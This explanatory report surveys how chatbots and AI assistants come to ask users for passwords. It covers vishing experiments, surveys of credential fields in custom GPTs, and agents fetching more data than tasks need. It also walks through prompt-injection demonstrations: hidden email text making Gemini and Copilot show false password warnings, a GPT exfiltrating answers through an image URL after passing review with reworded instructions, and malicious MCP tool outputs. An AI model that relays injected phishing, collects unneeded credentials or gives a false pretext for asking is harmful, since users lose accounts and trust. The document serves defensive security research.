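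### Automated phone calls and invented secrets

The clearest figures on password disclosure come from an experiment on voice phishing, or "vishing", in which a caller tries to talk someone into giving up secrets. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a system that makes such calls without a human operator. It transcribes the other person's speech, passes the text to GPT-4 Turbo and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

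They recruited 240 people on Prolific to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant had a web page of company information, some of it public and some sensitive, and took three calls from ViKing without knowing that the callers were machines. Two of the calls were harmless. In the third, the caller posed as a business partner who wanted the chief executive's direct number, as IT support asking for the secretary's username and password for a security update, or as a human resources officer who needed the secretary's social security number.

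There were four groups of 60 participants, and each group received a stronger warning than the one before. Figueiredo and colleagues list the failed calls by type of secret, so subtracting them gives the number of people who disclosed each type.

| Instructions before the calls | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Username and password | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
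| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Examples of what not to disclose, including passwords and direct numbers | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has already suffered such calls, and staff must protect its information | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Most of the drop in password disclosure came with the first general reminder, whereas the drop for the chief executive's number came only when the instructions gave direct phone numbers as an example. This is probably because people already know a password is confidential and only need reminding, while many would not think of a phone number that way. With only 20 people in each group, this explanation is tentative. Even after the strongest warning, given just minutes earlier, 6 of 20 people gave away the password.

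These percentages don't carry over to real employees or customers. The participants had nothing to lose by giving away invented secrets, and they were playing a secretary, whose job is to help callers. Both would tend to raise disclosure. But everyone had signed up for studies that may involve deception, which could have made them more suspicious than usual. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single percentage because all four groups played the same role, though Figueiredo and colleagues ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random.

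ViKing often interrupted people who were spelling out the password, and those calls failed more often. A text chatbot would not have this problem, so in that respect the password figures may be lower than they would be in a text chat. About four in ten of those who kept the secret put the caller off instead of refusing outright, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or suggesting an email. A secretary can do that easily, but a customer alone with a chatbot may have nobody to pass the question to.

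Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often. They suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the attack. But ViKing was set to end the call once it had collected the requested information, so successful calls would have been shorter anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence against gradual escalation.

After learning that the callers were machines, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that number, but if it is roughly right, many people gave secrets to a caller they thought was a machine. Customers of a support chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine, and this result gives little reason to expect that knowing makes them more careful.

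*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 4,100 US adults heard recordings of scam calls or read transcripts. The caller's persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of compliance, whether participants thought the caller was human or AI. People who often used AI were no better at recognising its voices than people who never did. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people did poorly at sorting 16 scam-style clips into human and AI voices. Participants in both studies judged scams with none of their own secrets at stake. The results help explain why synthetic callers are convincing, but they don't measure how many people would give one a password.

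### A field experiment with real numbers

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers tried ten variations of a telephone scam on 3,000 members of a university over one working week. The participants had no warning, and the callers sought their real Social Security numbers. Putting real secrets at risk avoids the main weakness of role-play, but a Social Security number is identity data, and people may guard a password differently. The calls predate chatbots built on large language models, so the experiment shows how people respond to a scam call in ordinary life, not how well a current model would make one.

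A forged caller ID had a significant effect on whether people revealed the number during the calls. On a phone, the caller ID is often the only visible sign of who is asking. In a support chat, the equivalent signs are the company's name and web address. When the broadband company's own chatbot asks for the portal password, both are genuine, so a customer who checks them carefully will find nothing wrong.

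## What surveys of published apps and agents found

Experiments have found that many people will answer intrusive questions, but they can't show how many real chatbots are built to ask for credentials. Researchers have looked for such chatbots mainly among custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions in ordinary language. Users had made more than three million by January 2024. Most only chat, search the web or make images. A small share also have Actions, OpenAI's name for tools that send data to a server outside the company.

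Every Action has a schema, much like the one for the broadband company's booking tool. In 2024, anyone with a public GPT's identifier could download its schemas from OpenAI's servers, so researchers could search thousands of apps for password fields without chatting with any of them.

### Password fields in custom GPTs

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected 119,274 custom GPTs in May 2024, mostly through unofficial directories, for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions, and these used 4,592 different Actions in total. An earlier preprint counted 2,596, so older citations give the lower number.

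The schemas contained 40,261 descriptions of data items, in several languages and with no standard wording. Three people labelled 1,000 of them by hand and drew up a list of data types. For each remaining description, software picked out the five labelled examples closest in meaning and gave them to GPT-4o, which chose a broad category and then a type. More than a third of the descriptions fitted no type at first, so the researchers had a newer model suggest additions and reviewed them by hand. The final list had 145 types, including five kinds of credential. The numbers of GPTs in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

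| Credential the Action can collect | Share of GPTs with Actions | Approximate number of GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 6.1% | 335 |
| Access token | 2.2% | 120 |
| Password | 0.7% | 40 |
| Cryptographic key | 0.2% | 10 |
| Verification code | 0.1% | 5 |
| Any of these | 9.1% | 500 |

The 9.1% figure covers all credentials, most of them API keys, and leaves out the great majority of GPTs, which have no Actions. Password fields appeared in about 28 Actions and in roughly one in 3,000 of all the GPTs. OpenAI's rules forbid collecting any of these credentials, so the apps that collected them stayed available despite breaking the rules.

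Three reviewers checked another 2,013 descriptions and agreed with GPT-4o's choice of type about 92% of the time. That average gives little information about GPT-4o's accuracy on a type as rare as passwords. If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled one description in a thousand as a password, it would have produced about 40 false password fields, more than the total it found. The real error rate is probably much smaller because the word "password" is hard to misread, but it is safer to describe the count as "a few dozen".

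The Actions generally collected credentials to sign in to online services and manage them for the user. For example, when Wu and colleagues asked Cax TaskPal, a GPT for managing tasks, to log in to their account, it replied that it needed a username and password for "the OAuth authentication process". They typed a made-up pair, and ChatGPT sent both to the Action's server. OAuth is meant to make such requests unnecessary, so this official-sounding explanation was wrong. The request came from the Action's design, which included fields for a username and password.

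Few developers told users what their Actions collected. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare the Actions' schemas with their privacy policies, and the two matched for only 5.8% of Actions. The policies omitted 92.6% of the credentials. Some policy links led to an empty page, Google's own policy or a tracking pixel.

### A second survey with a much higher count

In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues narrowed a collection of 343,122 GPTs to the 5,286 that had Actions with fields they could read reliably. Those GPTs used 44,102 fields. The researchers classified 779 as passwords, more than the 654 they classified as email addresses.

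The gap between 779 and about 28 probably comes from how the two teams counted. Carrillo and colleagues sorted fields into 83 categories, with none for API keys or access tokens. Their password category covers any "confidential string used to authenticate a user", so it probably includes many keys and tokens. They also seem to have counted a field again for each GPT that used it, while Wu and colleagues counted each Action once.

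Carrillo and colleagues' comparison of fields with privacy policies also supports this explanation. It included 473 entries for passwords. If each entry is a separate GPT, that is about 9% of their sample, almost the same as the 9.1% that Wu and colleagues found for all credentials together. Both surveys would then suggest that about one in eleven GPTs with Actions had a field for some kind of credential. The lower count is a better guide to how many had a field for passwords in the everyday sense.

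The two teams also used different classifiers. Carrillo and colleagues trained a small language model on 775 hand-labelled fields. It scored 0.87 on their categories, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o, on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. As far as they describe the comparison, GPT-4o had no retrieved examples to work from, so the result doesn't show that the classifier used by Wu and colleagues was equally weak.

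The surveys consistently found poor disclosure. Of the 473 password entries, only 2 had a privacy policy that mentioned all the personal data the GPT could send. Another 183 had a policy that was vague or covered only some of the data. The other 288 had no working policy, or one that mentioned none of it.

### Passwords that an app does not need

An app may need a password field to do its job, even if the design is unwise. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, looked for apps that collected data they didn't need. They sampled 10,000 GPTs and got nearly all of them to reveal their hidden instructions, using prompts such as one asking for the instructions in French. They then used a language model to compare the data each GPT's Actions collected with what the GPT was supposed to do.

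The model flagged 18 of 1,293 GPTs. The researchers tried these by hand, confirmed eight and rejected four as mistakes. Six of the eight collected email addresses they didn't need. One, which made online résumés, also asked for a "desired password". The server generated the password that protected the finished résumé, so the user's choice served no purpose. Wei and Xue point out that people may type a password they use elsewhere.

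Only eight failed the test, but it was narrow. An app that signs in to another service with the user's password needs that password, so it would pass. The researchers also sorted sensitive data into four groups (personal, conversational, financial and health), none specifically for credentials. They had the instructions of almost 10,000 GPTs and could have searched them for orders to ask for passwords, but they used them to study other questions, such as copying between developers.

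The three surveys are not independent, because all of them sampled the same store between April and June 2024 and two drew on the same unofficial directory. Carrillo and colleagues also describe a résumé builder, LeetCV, that requests names, email addresses and credentials, and it may be the same app that Wei and Xue found. The results describe one company's store as it was more than two years ago. They don't cover the support chatbots of banks or phone companies, whose tools are usually private.

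### From a field to a question

A schema shows what an app can collect, but the chatbot doesn't always ask the user for every field. To test this, Carrillo and colleagues rebuilt three Actions on their own servers and recorded what ChatGPT sent. One, based on LeetCV, had fields for an email address, a phone number, a job title and other details. ChatGPT filled in whatever the user had already mentioned and sent the other fields empty. A model that treated a password field this way would never ask for the password. Cax TaskPal did ask for one, so similar fields can lead to different behaviour.

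The value may also come from someone other than the user. A developer who pays for a search service could put the API key in the GPT's instructions, and the model would copy it into the field each time. That is poor practice, but no user would be asked for the key. The schema alone often doesn't show whose key the field is for, and API keys make up most of the credentials that Wu and colleagues counted. Password fields are ambiguous too, because a field called "password" may be for signing in to an existing account or for choosing a password for a new one.

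The surveys also undercount requests for credentials. A custom GPT with no Actions can still ask for a password in conversation, and the answer goes to OpenAI even though no outside server receives it. More than 95% of the GPTs that Wu and colleagues collected had no Actions, so a search of schemas couldn't detect such requests in them.

Some Actions collect the user's whole message, which could include a password. Wei and Xue found that 738 of the 1,568 GPTs with outside services collected conversational data such as questions and prompts. In another of the rebuilt Actions, the developer used the message field's description to tell the model to mask sensitive details such as names. ChatGPT sent the full message anyway, including the personal information. It would presumably have sent a password too, although the schema doesn't mention passwords.

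The surveys also count apps rather than conversations. Carrillo and colleagues report that custom GPTs that collect résumés had held more than 970,000 conversations in total, and those that collect medical histories about 8,000, but they give no total for GPTs with password fields. How much a few dozen such apps matter depends on how many people use them.

A schema also cannot show whether a developer is honest, because someone planning to steal passwords and someone who adds a password field out of inexperience could publish exactly the same one. Many developers do seem to have been inexperienced. Wu and colleagues found that nearly 2% of GPTs with Actions still contained "OpenAI Profile", an example Action that OpenAI had supplied to show developers how the feature worked. The developer who asked the model to mask names apparently believed that this would protect users.

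### An earlier survey that talked to the apps

In 2020 Guo, Lin and colleagues published *SkillExplorer*, a study of what apps for Amazon's and Google's voice assistants ask their users. The apps' code ran on developers' own servers, where the researchers couldn't read it, so they built a program that talked to the apps and worked through the possible replies. They tested about 30,000 apps and found more than 1,000 that requested private information without following the platforms' rules. That count covers private information in general, so it doesn't show how many of them asked for passwords. The apps followed fairly fixed scripts, which made them easier to explore than a language model that words its questions differently each time.

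### Agents that fetch more than a task needs

Newer agents often get information from files and databases instead of asking the user. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents take more data than they need. They prepared 1,182 tasks with invented records, set in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support. For each task, they decided in advance what data an agent needed and made sure it could finish with only that data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request those two fields or the patient's entire record. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to collect anything extra.

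All ten agents took data they didn't need, and the rate ranged from 6.77% to 51.95% of tasks. The lowest rate was for a small Llama model that completed only about half its tasks, and the highest was for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 86%. Agents that completed more tasks generally took unneeded data more often, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unneeded data in only 20.56% of tasks. An agent can therefore take unneeded data less often without being much less useful. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

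The researchers built every task around an opportunity to take too much information, so their results show how agents respond to that opportunity, not how often it arises. It may arise less often in everyday work. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues also report that *AgentRaft* (2026), which analysed tools in public registries, found that the tools widely exposed more personal data than necessary during ordinary use.

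These studies measure data that moves through tools, not questions put to people. In both cases the model has to decide what a task requires, so an agent that requests a whole medical record when it needs two fields might also ask a customer for more than it needs. But an agent that looks up everything it can might instead ask less, because it has less left to find out, as when the broadband chatbot finds the customer's postcode from a phone number. A question also takes up the customer's time and may be refused, while a database returns the record. Researchers would have to test the same agents on both to find out whether those that fetch too much also ask too much.

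### The missing rate

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often honest intake chatbots ask for passwords or other credentials unprompted. The 9.1% figure, which is the most likely to be mistaken for one, is the share of apps in one group that have a certain kind of field. It is not a share of conversations, and it doesn't separate honest developers from dishonest ones.

The benign chatbot in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, which obtained almost no personal details, is somewhat closer to an intake chatbot. This suggests that a model usually doesn't ask for such details without a reason. But the chatbot didn't have to open accounts or verify customers, which is when an intake chatbot would be most likely to ask for a password.

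An outside researcher could talk to many support chatbots, as in the voice-app study, and record every question they ask. Most of the chatbots would require a customer account before reaching an identity check, and any test calls they transferred to human staff would take up those people's time. Companies could far more easily count the requests in their own chat logs. They could start by searching the chatbot's messages for the word "password", though this would also return every message that warns customers never to share one.

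## Demonstrations of trusted assistants made to ask

Security researchers have repeatedly made well-known assistants ask users for their passwords, or send them to someone who would ask. Some wrote a hostile app or tool and connected it to the assistant. Others planted instructions in an email or document that the assistant would read.

### Voice apps that changed after review

The earliest of these demonstrations predates chatbots built on large language models. SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019) describes apps that the Berlin security firm built for two smart-speaker assistants, Amazon's Alexa and Google Home. These apps respond to set phrases, some with a slot for a detail such as the user's star sign. The platform transcribes whatever the user says in the slot and sends the text to the developer's server.

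SRLabs submitted harmless apps, then changed how they behaved after Amazon and Google had reviewed them. The changes did not trigger a second review. A user who opened one of the changed apps heard that it was unavailable in their country and would assume it had closed. The app kept running in silence, then announced a security update for the speaker and told the user to say a start command followed by their password. The platform handled the password like any other slot value and sent it to SRLabs' server. The silence probably made the request more convincing, because a user who thought the app had closed would take the voice for Amazon's or Google's own.

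According to Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019), SRLabs put eight apps in the stores, including fake horoscopes, and Amazon and Google blocked them. When SRLabs tested again that December, the attacks were still possible. SRLabs recommended that reviewers pay particular attention to any app whose speech includes the word "password". Naked Security told users to distrust any speaker app that asks for a password, because no regular app does. That rule is less reliable for chatbots, because some of the custom GPTs with password fields probably came from honest developers.

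### A game that asked for a password

*Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a custom GPT that the blogger built to play tic-tac-toe in November 2023, the month OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. Before the game, it asked the user for personal information, supposedly to ensure a good experience. Its instructions included email addresses and passwords in that information. ChatGPT then sent the user's answers to an outside server by loading a hidden image from it, with the answers attached to the image's web address. The GPT needed no Action for this, so the surveys of Action schemas would have missed it.

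OpenAI's publishing check rejected the first version, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but passed a slightly reworded one. The author then restricted it to people with the link, to keep it out of OpenAI's store, and reported it to OpenAI, which closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". Such a check can catch a developer who states a criminal purpose, but it is much less likely to catch one who gives an innocent reason for the same questions, because the instructions then look like those for ordinary intake.

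### Hostile tools in an honest app

A legitimate app can also connect its model to a malicious tool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied this risk in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). More than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, most from community developers. The researchers sorted the possible attacks into twelve categories and built a malicious server for each. They ran most of the servers in up to three apps, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, with five models that newer ones have since replaced.

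They classify phishing as a "tool output attack", in which the harmful text arrives with the result of a tool call. Models generally avoid writing scam messages themselves, but they may pass one on if it comes from a tool and looks legitimate. If the broadband chatbot used such a server to list available appointments, the list could come back with a note that the customer must first confirm a password on a linked page, and the chatbot might repeat the note in its answer.

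The server for this category succeeded in all 15 runs for each of ten pairings of app and model. The category includes phishing, but also false information, overloading the app, sending private data to outsiders and steering the model into actions the user never requested, so the result is not a success rate for phishing. No run involved a person who might believe the message. The result does show that none of the three apps filtered tool output before the model read it.

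An MCP server can also ask the user for more information directly during a task, through a feature called elicitation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that offers a free meal to users who enter a government ID number. In a related test, their server got Claude Desktop to display a form that requested sensitive information it didn't need. How many users would fill in the form is unknown.

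The researchers then generated 120 malicious servers, ten per category, and checked them with two security scanners. One scanner detected two of the ten tool-output servers, and the other detected none. Some servers update themselves each time they start, so a developer can add an attack after a user has inspected the code. SRLabs had exploited the same weakness in 2019.

### False warnings in Gemini

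Two demonstrations attacked Gemini, Google's assistant, using only a hostile email. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) describes a test by the security company HiddenLayer. The testers emailed themselves instructions in white text, which a reader would not see. When they asked Gemini in Gmail about the email's subject, it warned of a compromised password and directed them to reset it at a web address that imitated Google's.

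They also planted harmless instructions in a presentation's speaker notes and in a Google Drive document. In one Drive test, they asked Gemini to summarize a rant about bananas, and it gave the reply specified in the document with the planted instructions. The method also worked with a document shared from a different account, so an attacker might reach someone who never opened the hostile file and was asking Gemini about something else.

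Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, reported a similar attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in generative AI. The recipient opened an ordinary-looking email and clicked the button for a summary. Below the summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password was compromised and gave a telephone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to detect. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim still had to act on the warning.

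In both demonstrations, Gemini sent the user to a web page or a telephone line where the attacker would ask for the password, instead of asking for it in the chat. This suits an attacker who controls only an email, since a password typed into Gemini goes to Google. The attacker would need another trick to collect it, such as the hidden image in the tic-tac-toe GPT. Similarly, if hidden text on a router advice page makes the broadband chatbot ask for a password, the attacker still has to get the answer out of the conversation.

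### Why a warning from the assistant is more convincing

A reader who saw the same false warning in the email itself could check the sender's address, see that it wasn't Google's and recognize ordinary phishing. In Gemini's output, the warning appears without that address, in Google's own panel and in the same style as the accurate summary above it. The user also requested the summary, so the warning doesn't arrive unsolicited. Checking the original email doesn't help much, because the planted text is invisible there.

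A security alert from Google's assistant also seems plausible because Google runs the account and might well know that someone had stolen the password. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which describes similar tests of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, says that people have learned to distrust emails but not the panel that summarises them, and calls this effect "trust transfer". Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, says in Underhill's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026) that the most interesting result was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface.

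Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, make the same argument about Gemini. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked the assistant, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. They did not build a phishing version, but they point out that an attacker could substitute a link to a page that collects passwords, and that people trust Google's assistant more than emails or text messages.

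All of this is inferred from how people usually treat emails and software, and none of these researchers measured the effect. A direct test would show one group the warning in an email and another group the same words in a summary, then compare how many people in each group followed it. Some users might trust the summary less because they know assistants make mistakes.

### Google's response

Google marked HiddenLayer's 2024 report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but after Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025, it met with them and sped up work on its defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) lists five protections on top of training the model to resist planted instructions. The last column gives their likely effect on a false password warning, inferred from Google's descriptions.

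| Protection | What it does | Likely effect on a false password warning |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Detect malicious instructions in emails and files and leave that content out | Stop the warning if they recognise the planted text |
| Added security instructions | Remind the model to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content | Help if the model follows the reminder |
| Link and image checks | Remove links that look unsafe and block images from outside sites | May remove a link to a fake page, but not a telephone number |
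| User confirmation | Asks the user before risky operations, such as deleting calendar events | Little, because Gemini only displays text |
| Security notices | Tell the user when a defence has blocked something | None unless another protection has worked first |

The 0DIN report came out four weeks later, and Figueroa wrote that the technique still worked. According to Tom's Guide, Google replied that it was still introducing some of the protections and had no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. Google runs Gmail, so it is well placed to look for such emails, but it also has an interest in reassuring its users. Nassi and colleagues found in their own tests that the five protections were either ineffective or absent. Google told them it had since deployed several defences, including stronger confirmations and better link handling.

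Google now tells users on its help page for Gemini in Workspace that the assistant may warn them about suspicious content, leave it out of an answer or refuse to answer. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The team collects new attacks, generates variants of them and tests its products with and without each defence. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a false warning would still get through.

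### Later tests on other assistants

In early 2026, Permiso tried the same idea on Copilot in three places where it summarises email. When the planted instruction was short and obvious, Copilot detected it and refused to produce a summary. Results were less consistent when Permiso surrounded the instruction with a longer, more natural message. Outlook's summary button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included traces of the planted text. Its chat panel was usually more cautious, but followed the instruction in some email programs. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to its summary.

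Permiso used this to produce a security alert about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link for securing the account. In another test, the planted text made Copilot search for the user's recent Teams messages and put them into the link, so a click could send them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of Permiso's report in January and finished distributing a fix on 11 March 2026. Permiso describes what happened "in some cases" but gives no counts from which to calculate success rates.

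*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on a user's behalf, reports how often planted instructions worked. These told agents to take actions such as switching off a firewall, forwarding a summary of private emails or transferring cryptocurrency. Instructions hidden in emails worked in 2% to 20% of 50 tests, depending on which of five models ran the agent. Instructions in group chats worked more often. The researchers found that this was probably because the software passed group messages to the model in the same form as the user's messages, but labelled tool results as tool results.

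These rates may not apply to false warnings. An agent has to take a conspicuous step to move money, while an assistant that repeats a warning only adds a sentence to its answer. A model might be more likely to add the sentence, or it might recognise a fake security alert more easily because its training included so many examples of phishing.

### The study that found over 90% of custom GPTs vulnerable

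Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe by Design?*, reported that 91.22% of the custom GPTs they tested were vulnerable to phishing. They asked each GPT to write an email in the name of Citibank's IT security team that would get the recipient to click a malicious link, and counted the GPT as vulnerable if it wrote the email. The figure is therefore the share of GPTs that helped the person typing write a phishing email, and the test did not involve asking any user for a password.

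In a similar second test, for "social engineering", the researchers asked the GPTs for a message that used details from a victim's social media to lure the victim to a fake company login page, and 80.08% wrote one. Both results show that criminals could get help writing scam emails, but they don't show what a GPT would ask an ordinary user who wanted a recipe or a résumé.

Ogundoyin and colleagues describe 14,904 GPTs, but they tested only 200 from each of the two largest categories, so the percentages are based on about 4,650. They sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's own models, and none failed either test. Customisation therefore seems to have weakened a safeguard, at least in these GPTs, which developers created between November 2023 and January 2024.

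Part of the confusion arises because Ogundoyin and colleagues' study distinguishes "exploitable" GPTs, which an attacker can misuse, from "malicious" ones, which are built to do harm, but then uses the two words interchangeably. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's question. The tic-tac-toe GPT was malicious in this sense, while a writing assistant that drafts a scam email on request is exploitable but may never ask its own users for anything sensitive.

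### From possibility to harm

A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible against a particular product on a particular date. This refutes a claim that the product is safe and gives the company something to fix, but the finding can go out of date quickly. Permiso published its findings the day after Microsoft finished distributing the fix, so Copilot users with the update were no longer exposed to the attack as described.

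Measuring how often attackers use these methods requires evidence beyond demonstrations. SecurityWeek reports that Google's threat researchers searched stored copies of public web pages for known forms of planted instructions. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks. The search didn't cover private emails, which HiddenLayer and 0DIN used in their demonstrations and which outside researchers can't scan. The public record of the Copilot flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists its exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that assessment on 16 March, only four days after the flaw became public.

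Harm requires several more steps. For the 0DIN attack, the email has to get past the spam filter, the recipient has to request a summary, and Gemini has to follow the hidden instructions. The recipient then has to believe the warning, call the number and give out the password. Even then, the account may require a second proof of identity at sign-in. The researchers showed that Gemini could follow the instructions, but they did not test the later steps on real victims. Nassi and colleagues rated phishing as less likely to succeed than their other attacks because it depends on the user supplying the details. They still rated its potential effect on privacy as critical, because a user who does comply may hand over passwords and card numbers.

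## Reported cases

Criminals used chatbots to collect passwords before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022 the security company Trustwave, now part of LevelBlue, detected an email that led to a fake DHL support chat. LevelBlue's *Interactive Phishing* describes the fraud page by page.

### Scripted chatbots that imitated DHL and Facebook

The email linked to a PDF with DHL's branding, and a "Fix delivery" button in the PDF opened the chat. The chatbot first asked the recipient to confirm a tracking number. It then showed a picture of the item and asked whether to deliver it to a home or an office. When the recipient chose to schedule the delivery, a box asked them to copy numbers from an image, like the tests websites use to keep out automated programs. This test was only a picture embedded in the page. The next page asked for an email address, a password and a delivery address.

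The next page was a payment page, which checked that the card number was valid and identified the type of card. The last page asked for a one-time code. LevelBlue found this surprising because no earlier page had asked for a phone number. The thieves may not have needed one. If they tried to pay with the card while the victim waited, the bank would text a code to the phone it had on file, and the victim might type that code into the fake page. When the researchers entered random characters, the page displayed a message that the code had expired, but it accepted their fifth attempt.

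LevelBlue calls the program "chatbot-like" because its replies were prewritten in the page's code and the victim could only choose among a few options, so the program needed no language model.

LevelBlue's *Interactive Phishing Mark II* describes a similar fraud from later in 2022. An email warned Facebook users that their page had broken the rules and gave them 48 hours to appeal. A link in the email opened a conversation on Meta's real Messenger service with a chatbot that posed as Facebook support. The account behind the chatbot was an ordinary business page with no followers or posts and a name that looked like a case number.

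The chatbot repeated the warning and offered an "Appeal Now" button, which opened a fake support site. The site collected contact details and the name of the page, then opened a small window that asked for the password. Another page, with a countdown timer, asked for a six-digit code. The site could not generate a code and saved whatever number the victim typed. It then sent the victim to a real Facebook help article.

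A user who checked the web address at the start would have seen Meta's own domain, because the conversation took place in Messenger. The user could detect the fraud from the address only after leaving the chat. In Dark Reading's *Facebook Business Pages Targeted via Chatbot in Data-Harvesting Campaign*, Karl Sigler of Trustwave points out that the victim reaches something like a support channel, which asks for the information people expect tech support to request.

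Both frauds put small, harmless questions before the password, as in the "foot in the door" effect. LevelBlue suggests that a chatbot leads more visitors to complete the process, but it gives no figures for these sites. According to SecurityWeek's *Phishers Add Chatbot to the Phishing Lure*, Trustwave had found only one sample of the DHL fraud in its own data.

### Fake support chats since 2024

By December 2024 some criminals had replaced the chatbot's script, probably with a person. LevelBlue's *Beyond the Chatbot* describes emails that told Facebook users their accounts were locked. The emails were sent through Salesforce, a business software company, and linked to a fake Meta page with a live chat, where Trustwave's researchers posed as victims.

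A representative called "Joseph Turner" told the researchers that the first email address they gave, which was made up, did not belong to any Facebook account. In a second session, Turner asked for a screenshot of their business settings as proof of identity. The researchers pretended to be upset about losing access, and Turner asked for the account password as part of the troubleshooting. A panel beside the chat gave instructions for setting up two-factor authentication and asked for the setup key. Anyone with that key can generate the account's sign-in codes.

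The chat page kept sending data to an address whose name referred to the messaging service Telegram, so LevelBlue thinks the criminals may have used Telegram to write their replies. That suggests human operators, although a program can also send messages through Telegram. A language model could easily do Turner's work, as the automated phone calls in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues showed. But it is hard to find a well-documented case of a criminal's language model asking a real victim for a password.

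Several reports from 2026 describe something close to a chatbot asking for credentials. Markovic (2026), in *Rental phishing sites use live chat to win over hesitant travelers*, describes copies of holiday rental sites that the security company Fortra found and took down. The copies asked for passwords, personal details and card numbers, and one had a support chat beside the card form to reassure anyone who hesitated. A chat like that would look the same to the traveller whether a person, a script or a language model ran it.

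The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes a "human-operated" fraud that used the names of AI products to collect passwords and one-time codes. The fraud's sign-in windows were drawn inside the web page, which lets a criminal show a false address bar and fool even users who check the address.

Criminals have also published a chatbot on the real ChatGPT site. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress found a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6", a name that made it look like an official OpenAI model. It sent users to a fake security check, which got them to run a command that could install malware on a Windows computer. The malware could reach files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone. This is good evidence that criminals have used a language-model product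 as bait, much as the creator of the tic-tac-toe GPT warned in 2023, but it is not evidence of a chatbot asking for passwords. Malware with that much access could probably obtain them anyway.

Evidence that attackers have taken over a real company's support chat is weaker. IBM repeats reports that a rogue chatbot in the support chat of Xfinity, Comcast's broadband brand, sent customers to a page that asked for card numbers, but says only that this "may have happened". IBM's account doesn't establish who ran the chatbot or how it got there.

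Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports on a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service that companies use to build support chatbots. Someone who had compromised one chatbot could read its conversations, write messages in its name and, in some cases, interfere with other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw in November 2025, and Google patched it in June 2026. A Varonis executive said that attackers could have used it to get passwords and insurance details from customers. Neither company found any sign that someone had done so.

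### The Instagram account takeovers

In the best-documented case of 2026, Meta's AI support assistant asked for too little information. Meta had introduced the assistant for Facebook and Instagram that March. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* quotes the company's promise that the assistant could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets. Instagram users had wanted such a tool because recovering a locked account could take weeks.

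Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which hackers demonstrated the method. The attacker used a VPN to make their internet traffic appear to come from near the account owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to an account quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker typed the code into the chat, and the assistant displayed a "Reset Password" button.

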